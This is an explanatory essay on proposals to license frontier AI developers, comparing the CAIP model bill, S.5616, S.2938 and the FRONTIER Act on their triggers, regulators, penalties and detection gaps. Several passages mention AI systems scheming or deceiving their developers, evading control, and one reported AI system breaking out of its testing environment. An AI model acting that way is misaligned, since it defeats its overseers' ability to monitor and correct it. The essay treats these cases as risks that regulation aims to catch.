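# Licensing the builders of frontier AI: the proposals and the regulators they would need

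## What it means to license AI development, and where the idea came from

Licensing AI development would make it illegal for a company to train, or to release, certain AI models without first getting a license (or permit) from a public authority. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks in this way. Since 2023, legislators, AI companies and campaigners have proposed doing the same for the most capable AI models. People often use the word "license" more loosely, for instance for a duty to send an agency a form, which causes some of the confusion in this debate.

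### Frontier models and training compute

The proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. To make one, a developer collects a huge amount of text, code and other data, and has a program predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each round of guesses, the computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, so that later guesses are slightly better. After some months, the model has abilities that no engineer programmed, from translation to finding bugs in software. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer can release the model as a service that runs on its own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to copy.

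*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition covers models that could be dangerous, not just those shown to be, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will have. If a duty began only once somebody had shown a model to be dangerous, it would begin after the model existed, when a thief might already have the weights.

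Legislators therefore want a trigger that they can check before training starts. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example, and many US proposals start at the same figure. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 30,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 39 days. The threshold therefore applies to companies that can pay for a very large data center, and presumably also for compliance.

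Compute is a simple, objective measure, and models trained with more of it have tended to have broader and deeper abilities. But it is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate as engineers find ways to get more out of each operation. A future model just under the threshold may well do more than a present one just over it. The approach also depends on capable models remaining expensive to train. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could train one, governments might do better to concentrate on dangerous uses.

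### From disclosure to prohibition

A license sits near the strict end of a range of instruments.

| Instrument | What it demands of the developer | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | Publish specified facts, such as test results and known risks | The nutrition label on a box of cereal |
| Registration | Notify an authority, which cannot refuse | Registering a birth |
| Independent audit | Let an outsider check its practices against a standard | The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts |
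| Approval before release | Keep the model off the market until a regulator has judged the evidence | A new medicine |
| Permit before training | Start no work until a regulator agrees | A building permit |
| Prohibition | Do not do it at all | Leaded gasoline for cars |

The biggest step in this table is between audit and approval. Under disclosure, registration or an ordinary audit, a company may go ahead unless an official finds something wrong. Under approval regulation, the company must supply evidence about its product and wait for a regulator to judge it before the product can be sold or used. Delay by the regulator then costs the company money, whereas under the milder instruments it leaves the public exposed.

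Governments can also combine or rearrange the instruments. For example, a government can license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. Or it can leave developers free to train and release models but keep the power to issue an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent danger.

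### The work of a regulator

Whichever instrument a legislature chooses, somebody has to do the work. A licensing agency needs people for at least these jobs:

- Writing rules. In the United States the procedure is called rulemaking: an agency turns a statute into binding rules, normally after public comment.
- Reviewing applications. Engineers read a developer's test results and, if the agency can afford it, run tests of their own.
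- Inspecting. Someone has to visit and see whether the security described in the application exists.
- Investigating accidents, complaints and suspected violations, which requires legal power to demand documents.
- Enforcing, by published findings, fines, or suspension and withdrawal of the license.
- Defending decisions in court, against companies that were refused and sometimes against people who think a company should have been.

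The agency has to recruit from several professions, because an engineer who can test a model is rarely the right person to defend a refusal to grant a license before a judge. Administrative capacity means the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that let an agency do its job. An agency that lacks it can delegate part of the checking to private bodies, or even to the regulated company's own employees.

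Governments count agency staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time post or two half-time ones. The money to pay them comes mainly from appropriations or user fees. Appropriations are money that a legislature approves, in the United States normally every year, so a Congress hostile to a regulator can cut its funding without repealing any law. User fees are charges on the regulated companies. They save taxpayers money and can grow with the number of applications, but they also make an agency's income depend on the firms it judges. That dependence is one reason people worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's.

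### Where the idea came from

Lawyers had worked out versions of an AI licensing agency before frontier models existed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers would submit their source code and test results, and the agency's staff would run further tests. The agency could not ban anything, but certification would affect liability. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. If the system was uncertified, the companies involved would be liable even if they had been careful, and the victim could collect the full damages from any of them, from designer to operator.

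Scherer would have certified AI systems rather than their developers, sometimes only for use in certain settings, and certification would have given protection against lawsuits. He chose this design because he thought an agency with the power to ban products would stifle innovation. He also thought AI research was hard to police in advance, since it needed little physical infrastructure and its contributors could be scattered around the world. That was a fair description in 2016, but it fits poorly with a training run that fills a data center. Relying on damages has another problem, since no court can collect more than the defendants own. Scherer acknowledged that AI might need to be approved the way medicines are if it posed a catastrophic risk.

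*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency for the most complex and dangerous algorithms, similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale in the United States. The agency would not review most software. For the rest, a developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and the license would cover the product only for that use. The agency might, for example, approve a driving algorithm for highways only and penalize anyone who marketed it for city streets.

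Tutt's reasons contradict Scherer's reliance on the courts. When a learning algorithm fails, even its makers may be unable to say why, so lawsuits would be slow to correct it, and an algorithm that runs a power grid can do grave harm before anyone sues. Tutt also wanted one national regulator instead of fifty state ones, because algorithms cross state lines easily and he expected the states to set different safety standards. A national regulator raises the question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He also opposed dividing the job among existing federal agencies, which might regulate the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone.

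Tutt gave an example of what an applicant might have to prove: with 95% confidence, a self-driving car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the usual statistics, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to establish that. A regulator can count miles and accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and it's hard to see what unit would replace the mile. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warned in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* that this kind of agency could end up doing box-ticking certification and distract from existing enforcement powers.

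The idea reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed it to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. As Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records, he asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts to check the results. The scheme would have required a license to develop a model as well as to release it. Altman justified it by the power of future systems and told the senators that existing models did not need it.

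Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which AI models should require a license. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved, and that he would prefer to define the threshold by capabilities. He suggested two, the ability to manipulate what people believe or do and the ability to help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would not need a license.

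The other witnesses disagreed about how much of this Congress needed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before a product went out to a hundred million people, and an agency able to recall products afterward. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and to work through existing agencies, because waiting for a new one could delay action on present harms. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which would make it hard to regulate by use. I think Hirono had the stronger argument about general-purpose models, but Montgomery's point about delay still holds. Senator Chris Coons replied to Montgomery that the existing agencies lack money and powers, but a new agency would lack them too unless Congress provided them.

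OpenAI went further on May 22. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

Anderljung and colleagues, who published their white paper that July, were more cautious about licenses than Altman had been. They began with voluntary standards, then added a supervisory authority that could fine violators, and reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. Like Altman, they thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A government could license either the company or the activity, and could require the license before a model is developed or before it is deployed. A license to deploy would resemble drug approval, while a license to develop would depend on things a regulator can examine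 before the model exists, such as protection against theft and a risk assessment for the planned training run.

They argue that licensing should start at development because much can go wrong before release. Someone can steal or leak the weights, and the developer's own staff and outside testers already use the model. Some models may never go on general release, because a developer might, for example, use one to create intellectual property and distribute that instead. There are precedents for licensing at this stage. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator has to judge the company and its forecasts. The white paper also acknowledged that licenses could concentrate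 power in the companies that hold them, that governments could abuse the power to withhold them, and that rules written too early could lock in poor tests.

In September 2023 the senators who led the May hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed its five pillars, the first of which was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), companies would need a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The framework therefore covered both the powerful models that concerned Altman and the risky uses that concerned Montgomery, which made it much broader than what Altman had asked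 for.

Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* noted that the oversight body could audit license applicants. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), instead described a duty to register. The difference between licensing and registration is whether the body could turn a company away, and the framework, as an outline, leaves much of that to the eventual bill.

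Four questions separate these schemes from one another, and they apply equally well to any later one:

- What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of compute, a capability or a use. Compute is the easiest to check in advance and says the least about danger.
- Who judges? Scherer and Tutt wanted a specialist agency. Altman wanted outside experts as well.
- What happens on refusal? Under Scherer's plan the company could sell anyway and face heavier liability. Under Tutt's it could not sell.
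- Who pays? Scherer would have had his agency run a compensation fund for victims of certified systems, and left open whether fees or appropriations would fill it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

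## A permit before training: the bills of 2024 and 2025

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 was an outline. Three more detailed texts followed over the next two years, and only the first would have required a company to ask permission before training a model.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete draft bill offered to Congress as model legislation (CAIP, *Release*, 2024). In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). Hawley and Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938).

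| | CAIP model bill | S.5616 | S.2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Registration from 10^24 operations; permits for models that are dangerous or near the frontier | Over 10^26 operations, plus conditions on purpose and US access | Over 10^26 operations |
| Power over the developer | Permits for hardware, training, weights and release | Office can forbid release | No release without joining a testing program |
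| Evidence | Safety plans, scored by officials | Developer's results on the office's own test | Code, data and weights, on request |
| Time limit | 60 days per application | 90 days per review | None |
| Maximum penalty | 25 years in prison | 10 years in prison; $1 million a day | No maximum; fines start at $1 million a day |
| Head | Administrator, confirmed by the Senate | Under Secretary of Commerce, confirmed by the Senate | Secretary of Energy |
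| Money | Application fees, amount unspecified | $50 million authorized | None authorized |
| Fate | No sponsor at publication | Died in committee | Referred to committee |

An example shows how the three differ. A company wants to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, close to the frontier. It has rented 30,000 chips in one American data center, and each chip can perform a quadrillion operations a second. If the chips average half that speed, training takes about five months.

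### The CAIP bill: four permits for one model

CAIP proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, in a draft bill that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed clause by clause in *RTFB*. The draft sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations start in the lowest tier and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, the developer must register a training plan that gives the maximum compute, the location, the purpose and the final scores on certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability), which Mowshowitz found strange to ask for before training. The developer must then test the model every month. If it reaches 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer must stop training and report, because the model now counts as high-concern.

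A model is also high-concern if it has a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier. The imaginary model meets the frontier criterion, so the project needs four permits.

The first permit is for hardware and covers only a particular set of chips. Adding another 10,000 chips halfway through would probably require a new application. The applicant, presumably the owner of the data center, has to show how it checks its customers, secures its computers and guards against physical theft.

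The training permit has more requirements. The company must state the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they would be safe, and give a theory that predicts how they will develop. It must also have a compute budget, a schedule, protection against the model escaping during training, and a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, which might include a full halt.

The agency would pick three officials at random, whom the draft calls AI Judges, to decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve, refuse, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as outside audits or compulsory insurance. A refused company could go to an appeal board and then to court.

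Another permit covers possession of the weights, and the last covers deployment to a particular set of users. The deployment application must include a plan to monitor the model and shut it down, and evidence that the model is robustly aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend even in unfamiliar conditions. If our company waits 60 days before training and another 60 after it, the waits add four months to a five-month project. Preparing the second application early would help, but the permit is for the final version of the model. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, can use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

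The draft also has a tier above high-concern, for extremely high-concern systems. It gives the agency 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to set requirements for deployment. The agency would consider, among other things, whether the developer has mathematical proof of alignment. Mowshowitz thought that no such system could currently qualify, which would make the tier a ban until the science improved.

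Mowshowitz supported most of the structure but disliked the scoring. Officials would consider an applicant's resources and reputation, and the draft does not set a passing score. A company could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what would be enough, and an administration could use the discretion to keep out newcomers or people it disliked. But Mowshowitz also thought that a developer determined to get around fixed rules could satisfy their wording and defeat their purpose, unless the rules were much stricter for everyone. CAIP chose discretion, so its system would depend heavily on the quality of the officials.

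The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary for many posts. But its senior officials could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules protect against regulatory capture but exclude many of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

Under these penalties, a company that expected to be refused a permit would be better off not applying. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without having applied would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year.

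The President could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with the approval of Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier work. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, defended these powers in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, pointing out that they would lapse after two months unless the President approved them.

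Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the CAIP draft the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. His best evidence was a clause that would have made it easier for the agency to reissue a rule after Congress had disapproved it. An agency may not reissue a disapproved rule in substantially the same form, but under the draft, changing one important threshold or penalty by 20% would have been enough to make it a different rule. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the bill, wanted this clause removed.

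The draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a news report quoted in a LessWrong post on the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In April 2025, CAIP published a new version, *Model Legislation* (2025), which based permits on independent private audits. The agency would review the audits and issue deployment permits, according to CAIP's announcement. CAIP soon closed for lack of funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 also uses private auditors, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes registration and a yearly audit.

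### S.5616: a veto before release

Under Romney's bill, our company could begin training without asking anyone for permission. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce and would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations if people in the United States can use them and they are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations.

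During training, the company would still have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. It would also have to protect the model's weights according to federal cybersecurity standards, and report on both the red-teaming and the security.

Before release, the company would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The evaluation would compare what someone could do with the model to what the same person could do without access to any covered frontier model. It would be limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that deceived its own developers would be outside the office's remit unless the deception contributed to one of those risks.

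After accepting the company's notice, the Under Secretary may open a review and has 90 days to finish it. If the company has not done enough to reduce the risks, the Under Secretary can prohibit deployment, and must notify the company within five days of finishing the review. The company can then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, either of which can take up to 90 days.

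This is weaker than approval regulation, because the Under Secretary doesn't have to review every model and a company can deploy without a positive decision. The bill also seems to have a gap. It forbids anyone to deploy a model that the office has already prohibited, but no clause requires a company to wait while the office decides. Read literally, it lets a company release a model the day after submitting its results. The Secretary of Commerce may issue regulations on timelines and could presumably close the gap that way, but a waiting requirement is too important to leave to a later regulation.

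The bill would authorize $50 million for the office for an unspecified period, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The office could hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. Eight agencies, from the Department of Energy to the National Security Agency, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024. The Congress ended two weeks later, and the bill died with it.

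### S.2938: compulsory testing with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy instead of Commerce. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which compared options for a federal AI regulator, gave the main reasons for choosing Energy: the department has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information. The framework's other options were Commerce, a new agency, and an interagency body modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States.

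The bill would give the department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. A company would become a covered developer, and have to take part, as soon as it took steps to start a training run above 10^26 operations, though it would not need permission to train. The department could demand its source code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. A company that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

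The department would test for many more dangers than Commerce would. Besides weaponization and threats to infrastructure, its tests would cover loss of control and scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it. The definition of loss of control includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions. Taken literally, that covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three, so the department would need to separate serious incidents from ordinary faults.

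After the tests, the company receives a formal report on the risks, but S.2938 doesn't make release depend on its findings. Even if the department found that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company could still release it, as long as the company had participated and handed over what the department requested. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so a slow department could block a release indefinitely if "participate" means completing them. If it only means enrolling, the company could sell the model before the tests are done.

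The bill makes more sense as a first step toward permanent oversight. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements, and it would update the plan every year until the program expired after seven years. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the arrangement a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to become an active one. Congress would still have to vote for that, so it isn't certain, but the bill plainly prepares for licensing. However, the bill authorizes no money for the tests, and without testers the department would collect little of the evidence its recommendations are supposed to rest on.

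Giving the department a copy of the weights for testing would create another copy that a foreign intelligence service could steal, so the department would have to protect it at least as well as the company protects its own.

The latest action LegisLetter lists for S. 2938 is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. The AGORA archive of AI legislation, which collected the text in February 2026, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted.

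### Finding a run that nobody declared

All these duties begin when a company identifies itself. If our company kept quiet, an agency could notice it in four ways, but the bills rely on some of these far more than others.

**Chip sales.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the sellers know who bought them. CAIP's agency would have tracked high-performance AI hardware, so it could have compared the list of large owners with its list of permits. Mowshowitz complained that the draft was unclear about which hardware counted. S.5616 requires sellers of advanced chips to identify only their foreign customers. S.2938 has no such requirement, but the department's plan for Congress must include proposals for monitoring hardware and cloud computing.

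Our company rents its chips, so it may not appear in any sales record, but its cloud provider knows who it is, how many chips it uses and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives the most operations the company could have performed, about 4 × 10^26 over five months. That is enough to justify a question, but it doesn't prove that the company trained a model, because it could have used the same chips to run a finished model for its customers. If the company rents half its chips from another provider, each provider sees only half of the total, and somebody has to combine their records. Under S.5616 cloud providers would record the name, internet address, location and ultimate ownership of foreign customers, but an American company using an American cloud would not be covered by this requirement.

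S.5616 requires owners to report the location and ownership of any data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a facility would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model, in under 12 days. The imaginary company's 30,000 chips have a capacity of 3 × 10^19 operations a second, less than a third of the reporting threshold, but even at half speed they would reach the frontier-model threshold in about 11 weeks. (Many chips run faster at lower numerical precision, so the result would depend on how the office counted.) The data-center threshold is therefore too high to cover every facility that could train a frontier model. Even above that threshold, owners don't have to disclose who is using the chips or what for.

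Employees can confirm that a developer trained a model, whereas hardware records show only that it could have. Engineers have to plan, monitor and repair a training run, and several of them will know how much compute it used. CAIP's draft protects people who report violations, but neither Senate bill has such a clause, which is surprising given how small a burden it would impose.

The two Senate bills are therefore bad at detecting undeclared training, though this matters less than it would for a law that required permits. Both apply mainly when a model is released, and a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. It could still use one secretly in-house, which neither bill forbids. CAIP's permit would cover internal use, so good detection was much more important to its proposal.

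### Smaller, cheaper and foreign runs

A company could also try to escape a licensing law by spreading a training run over several data centers. This would not change its legal position, since both Senate bills count the compute used to train the model wherever the chips are. But the run would be harder to detect, because S.5616 defines a data center as a set of machines in one place, and a company could keep each site below the reporting threshold. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, thought the CAIP draft did not adequately address this, and cited a Google paper on training without a large stock of specialized hardware in one place. Mowshowitz replied that distributed training would be very inefficient, and hard to scale up to dangerous models, for some time. That answer is reasonable for training spread across thousands of small computers, but less so for training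 spread across three large data centers.

How a law counts compute matters too. CAIP's initial thresholds refer to the *final* training run, so a developer might stay under them by doing more of the work in earlier runs. S.5616 includes people who fine-tune a model, or train a finished model a little further for a new purpose. It doesn't specify whether someone who fine-tunes another company's large model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, a university laboratory that adjusts a published model could need a federal review. Otherwise, a company could start from a published model and stay far below the threshold.

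A bigger problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, our company could wait eight months and train an equally good model with 10^26 operations, and it would have no obligations to the Senate's regulators. After two years, it would need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

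CAIP dealt with this better than the senators did. Its agency would review the high-concern thresholds every year, and the monthly tests would detect a model that was more capable than expected from its compute. Under S.5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. S.2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution. This leaves an important decision to elected politicians, but risks keeping the threshold at 10^26 long after it is no longer very useful.

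The company could also train abroad. S.5616 would apply if people in the United States could use the model, and S.2938 if the company released it in American commerce. A foreign company with American customers and assets would have good reason to obey, but one that had neither and posted its weights on a foreign website would have little to fear from an American fine. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *RTFB* complained that the CAIP bill seemed to assume that only the United States could develop anything new. The draft does ask applicants how they will keep their models out of countries without adequate safety laws, but only an international limit on training could reach models built in those countries.

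### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in 2023, soon after Altman's testimony. They treated licensing as a form of nonproliferation, an attempt to restrict a technology to a few approved parties.

Their argument about feasibility starts from the falling cost of training large models. The methods are widely known, and chips and algorithms keep improving, so more and more organizations can build a model of any given ability. To stop them, a government would have to watch a growing number of people and get other governments to do the same.

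On effectiveness, they argued that licenses would favor the largest companies. If most software then depended on a handful of models, one flaw could affect all of it at once. They preferred to strengthen the defenses of potential targets. For example, a government worried about AI-assisted hacking can help hospitals and power companies fix their software, which also protects them from hackers who don't use AI.

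The numbers support the first part of this claim. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the hypothetical training run costs about $220 million. If the compute required keeps halving every eight months, an equally capable model would cost under $30 million two years later, even at the same chip prices. Many companies and every sizable government could afford that.

The cost of the most expensive training runs, however, has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024). A regulator that kept its focus on the newest and largest runs would deal with a few rich companies, even as the abilities of earlier models spread. So licensing the frontier may well be feasible, but it probably would not keep a particular ability scarce for long.

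How much that achieves depends partly on how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. If the gap is still about that size, holding back a dangerous ability at the leading companies gives everyone else about three months to prepare. That might be enough time to patch important software, but hardly enough to build new systems for detecting epidemics. The two waits for CAIP's permits would together last longer than the gap.

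Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against licensing meant to stop misuse, since a criminal can use whichever model is available. It is weaker against licensing meant to prevent accidents in the developer's own laboratory. If a new model might escape its developer's control during training, the first company to build it faces that risk before anyone else, and requiring a plan for halting the run could help even if a competitor catches up three months later. Their point about concentration is harder to answer, because although the cost of training already keeps most companies out, an official with the discretion that CAIP proposed could easily keep out more.

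### Developers who publish their weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines without sending private data to the developer, adapt it and study how it works. Developers who publish weights object that a licensing law designed for models their makers can monitor and withdraw would in effect ban publishing.

They have a strong case on the CAIP bill. Mowshowitz, who favors restrictions, went through its criteria for a deployment permit and concluded that a model with published weights would fail most of them. The developer can't trace what people do with their copies, keep copies out of particular countries, prevent risky modifications or shut the model down. It also can't promise that the model will stay aligned, since others can train the safeguards away. Under the draft, officials must weigh the benefits of open development and may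 not refuse permits automatically, but Mowshowitz could not see how an honest official would approve such a model under those criteria if it were high-concern. He thought this was the right outcome, and that no compromise would satisfy both sides.

The main argument for his position is that publication is irreversible. If a company discovers that a model on its own servers can help someone make a weapon, it can switch off access the same day. Once thousands of people have the weights, neither the company nor a government can recover every copy. A regulator therefore has to decide before publication, with whatever evidence it has then.

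Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the CAIP draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak or publish. Mowshowitz dismissed this as the kind of thing Cato always says. The objection is probably stronger against a permit to publish weights than against one to operate 30,000 chips, which looks more like an ordinary industrial permit.

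Both Senate bills count publishing a model's weights as deployment. Under S.2938, the developer could publish after complying with the testing program, whatever the report contained. Under S.5616, the office would have to decide whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it might largely discount safeguards that a user can remove.

S.5616 measures a model's danger against what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Defenders of open models often argue that a regulator should instead measure how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. If a foreign developer had already published a model as good at designing pathogens as an American company's new one, the office would still judge the American model as if the foreign one did not exist. It could therefore prohibit a release that made almost no difference to anyone's ability to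 do harm.

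## The FRONTIER Act: a federal office that licenses private auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Department of Commerce would license private organizations to audit the largest developers. Each of those developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but companies would not need permission to train or release frontier models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed to that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

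### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which settles a question that S.5616 left open. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a published frontier model would probably become a frontier developer itself, with the lightest set of duties.

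| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties, added to those of the tier below | Report on each new model; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; summarize internal risks every three months | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

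Three imaginary companies each have a model above the compute threshold. Alder has spent $1.2 billion on AI in the past three years and earned $300 million, which makes it a large developer. Birch has spent $30 billion and earned $15 billion, which makes it a very large one. Cedar has spent $12 billion and earned nothing, because it is keeping its model for its own research.

Cedar has spent ten times as much as Alder but belongs in the bottom tier. A company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter either upper tier, and Cedar fails the revenue test for each. It needs no framework, auditor or IVO. If Cedar never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it. Its only regular duty is to report serious incidents.

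Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, defended the tiers as a way to spare startups from red tape. That is a good reason to exempt a company with little money, but a company that can spend $12 billion can afford an auditor. A spending test alone would exempt small companies and still cover Cedar.

A rich parent company might not change the result. The bill adds together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company connected *through an intermediary*. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns Cedar directly. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could fix the definition with a few words.

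The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, taking gains in training efficiency into account, but only Congress could extend the Act to dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Reports, frameworks and yearly audits

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments done under the developer's framework. Developers in the bottom tier wouldn't need a framework, so they may have no results to publish.

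The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also happen in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
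- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. If an AI agent left its testing environment for ten minutes and did no damage, the developer would have to decide whether that counted as loss of control. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

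Large developers like Alder would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them;
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- uses outsiders to check its assessments;
- protects unpublished weights from theft;
- responds to incidents.

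Alder would choose its own thresholds, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements made every company name the test results that would stop a release, Alder would break the law by releasing a model despite such results. A less ambitious Under Secretary could accept a framework that promised only careful consideration.

Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether Alder had followed its framework. The auditor doesn't need a government license. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Alder may not make payment depend on the result. Alder must provide the necessary records, systems and staff, though it can forbid the auditor to copy documents or even take notes. Alder then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

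Alder would also have to register each year, name its main owners and pay a fee. It couldn't legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. This requirement is weaker than a license because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a company that files the required information.

Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day each. Failure to register costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company that has spent $1 billion on AI could pay without much trouble. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who signs up to receive the reports can also ask a court to order compliance.

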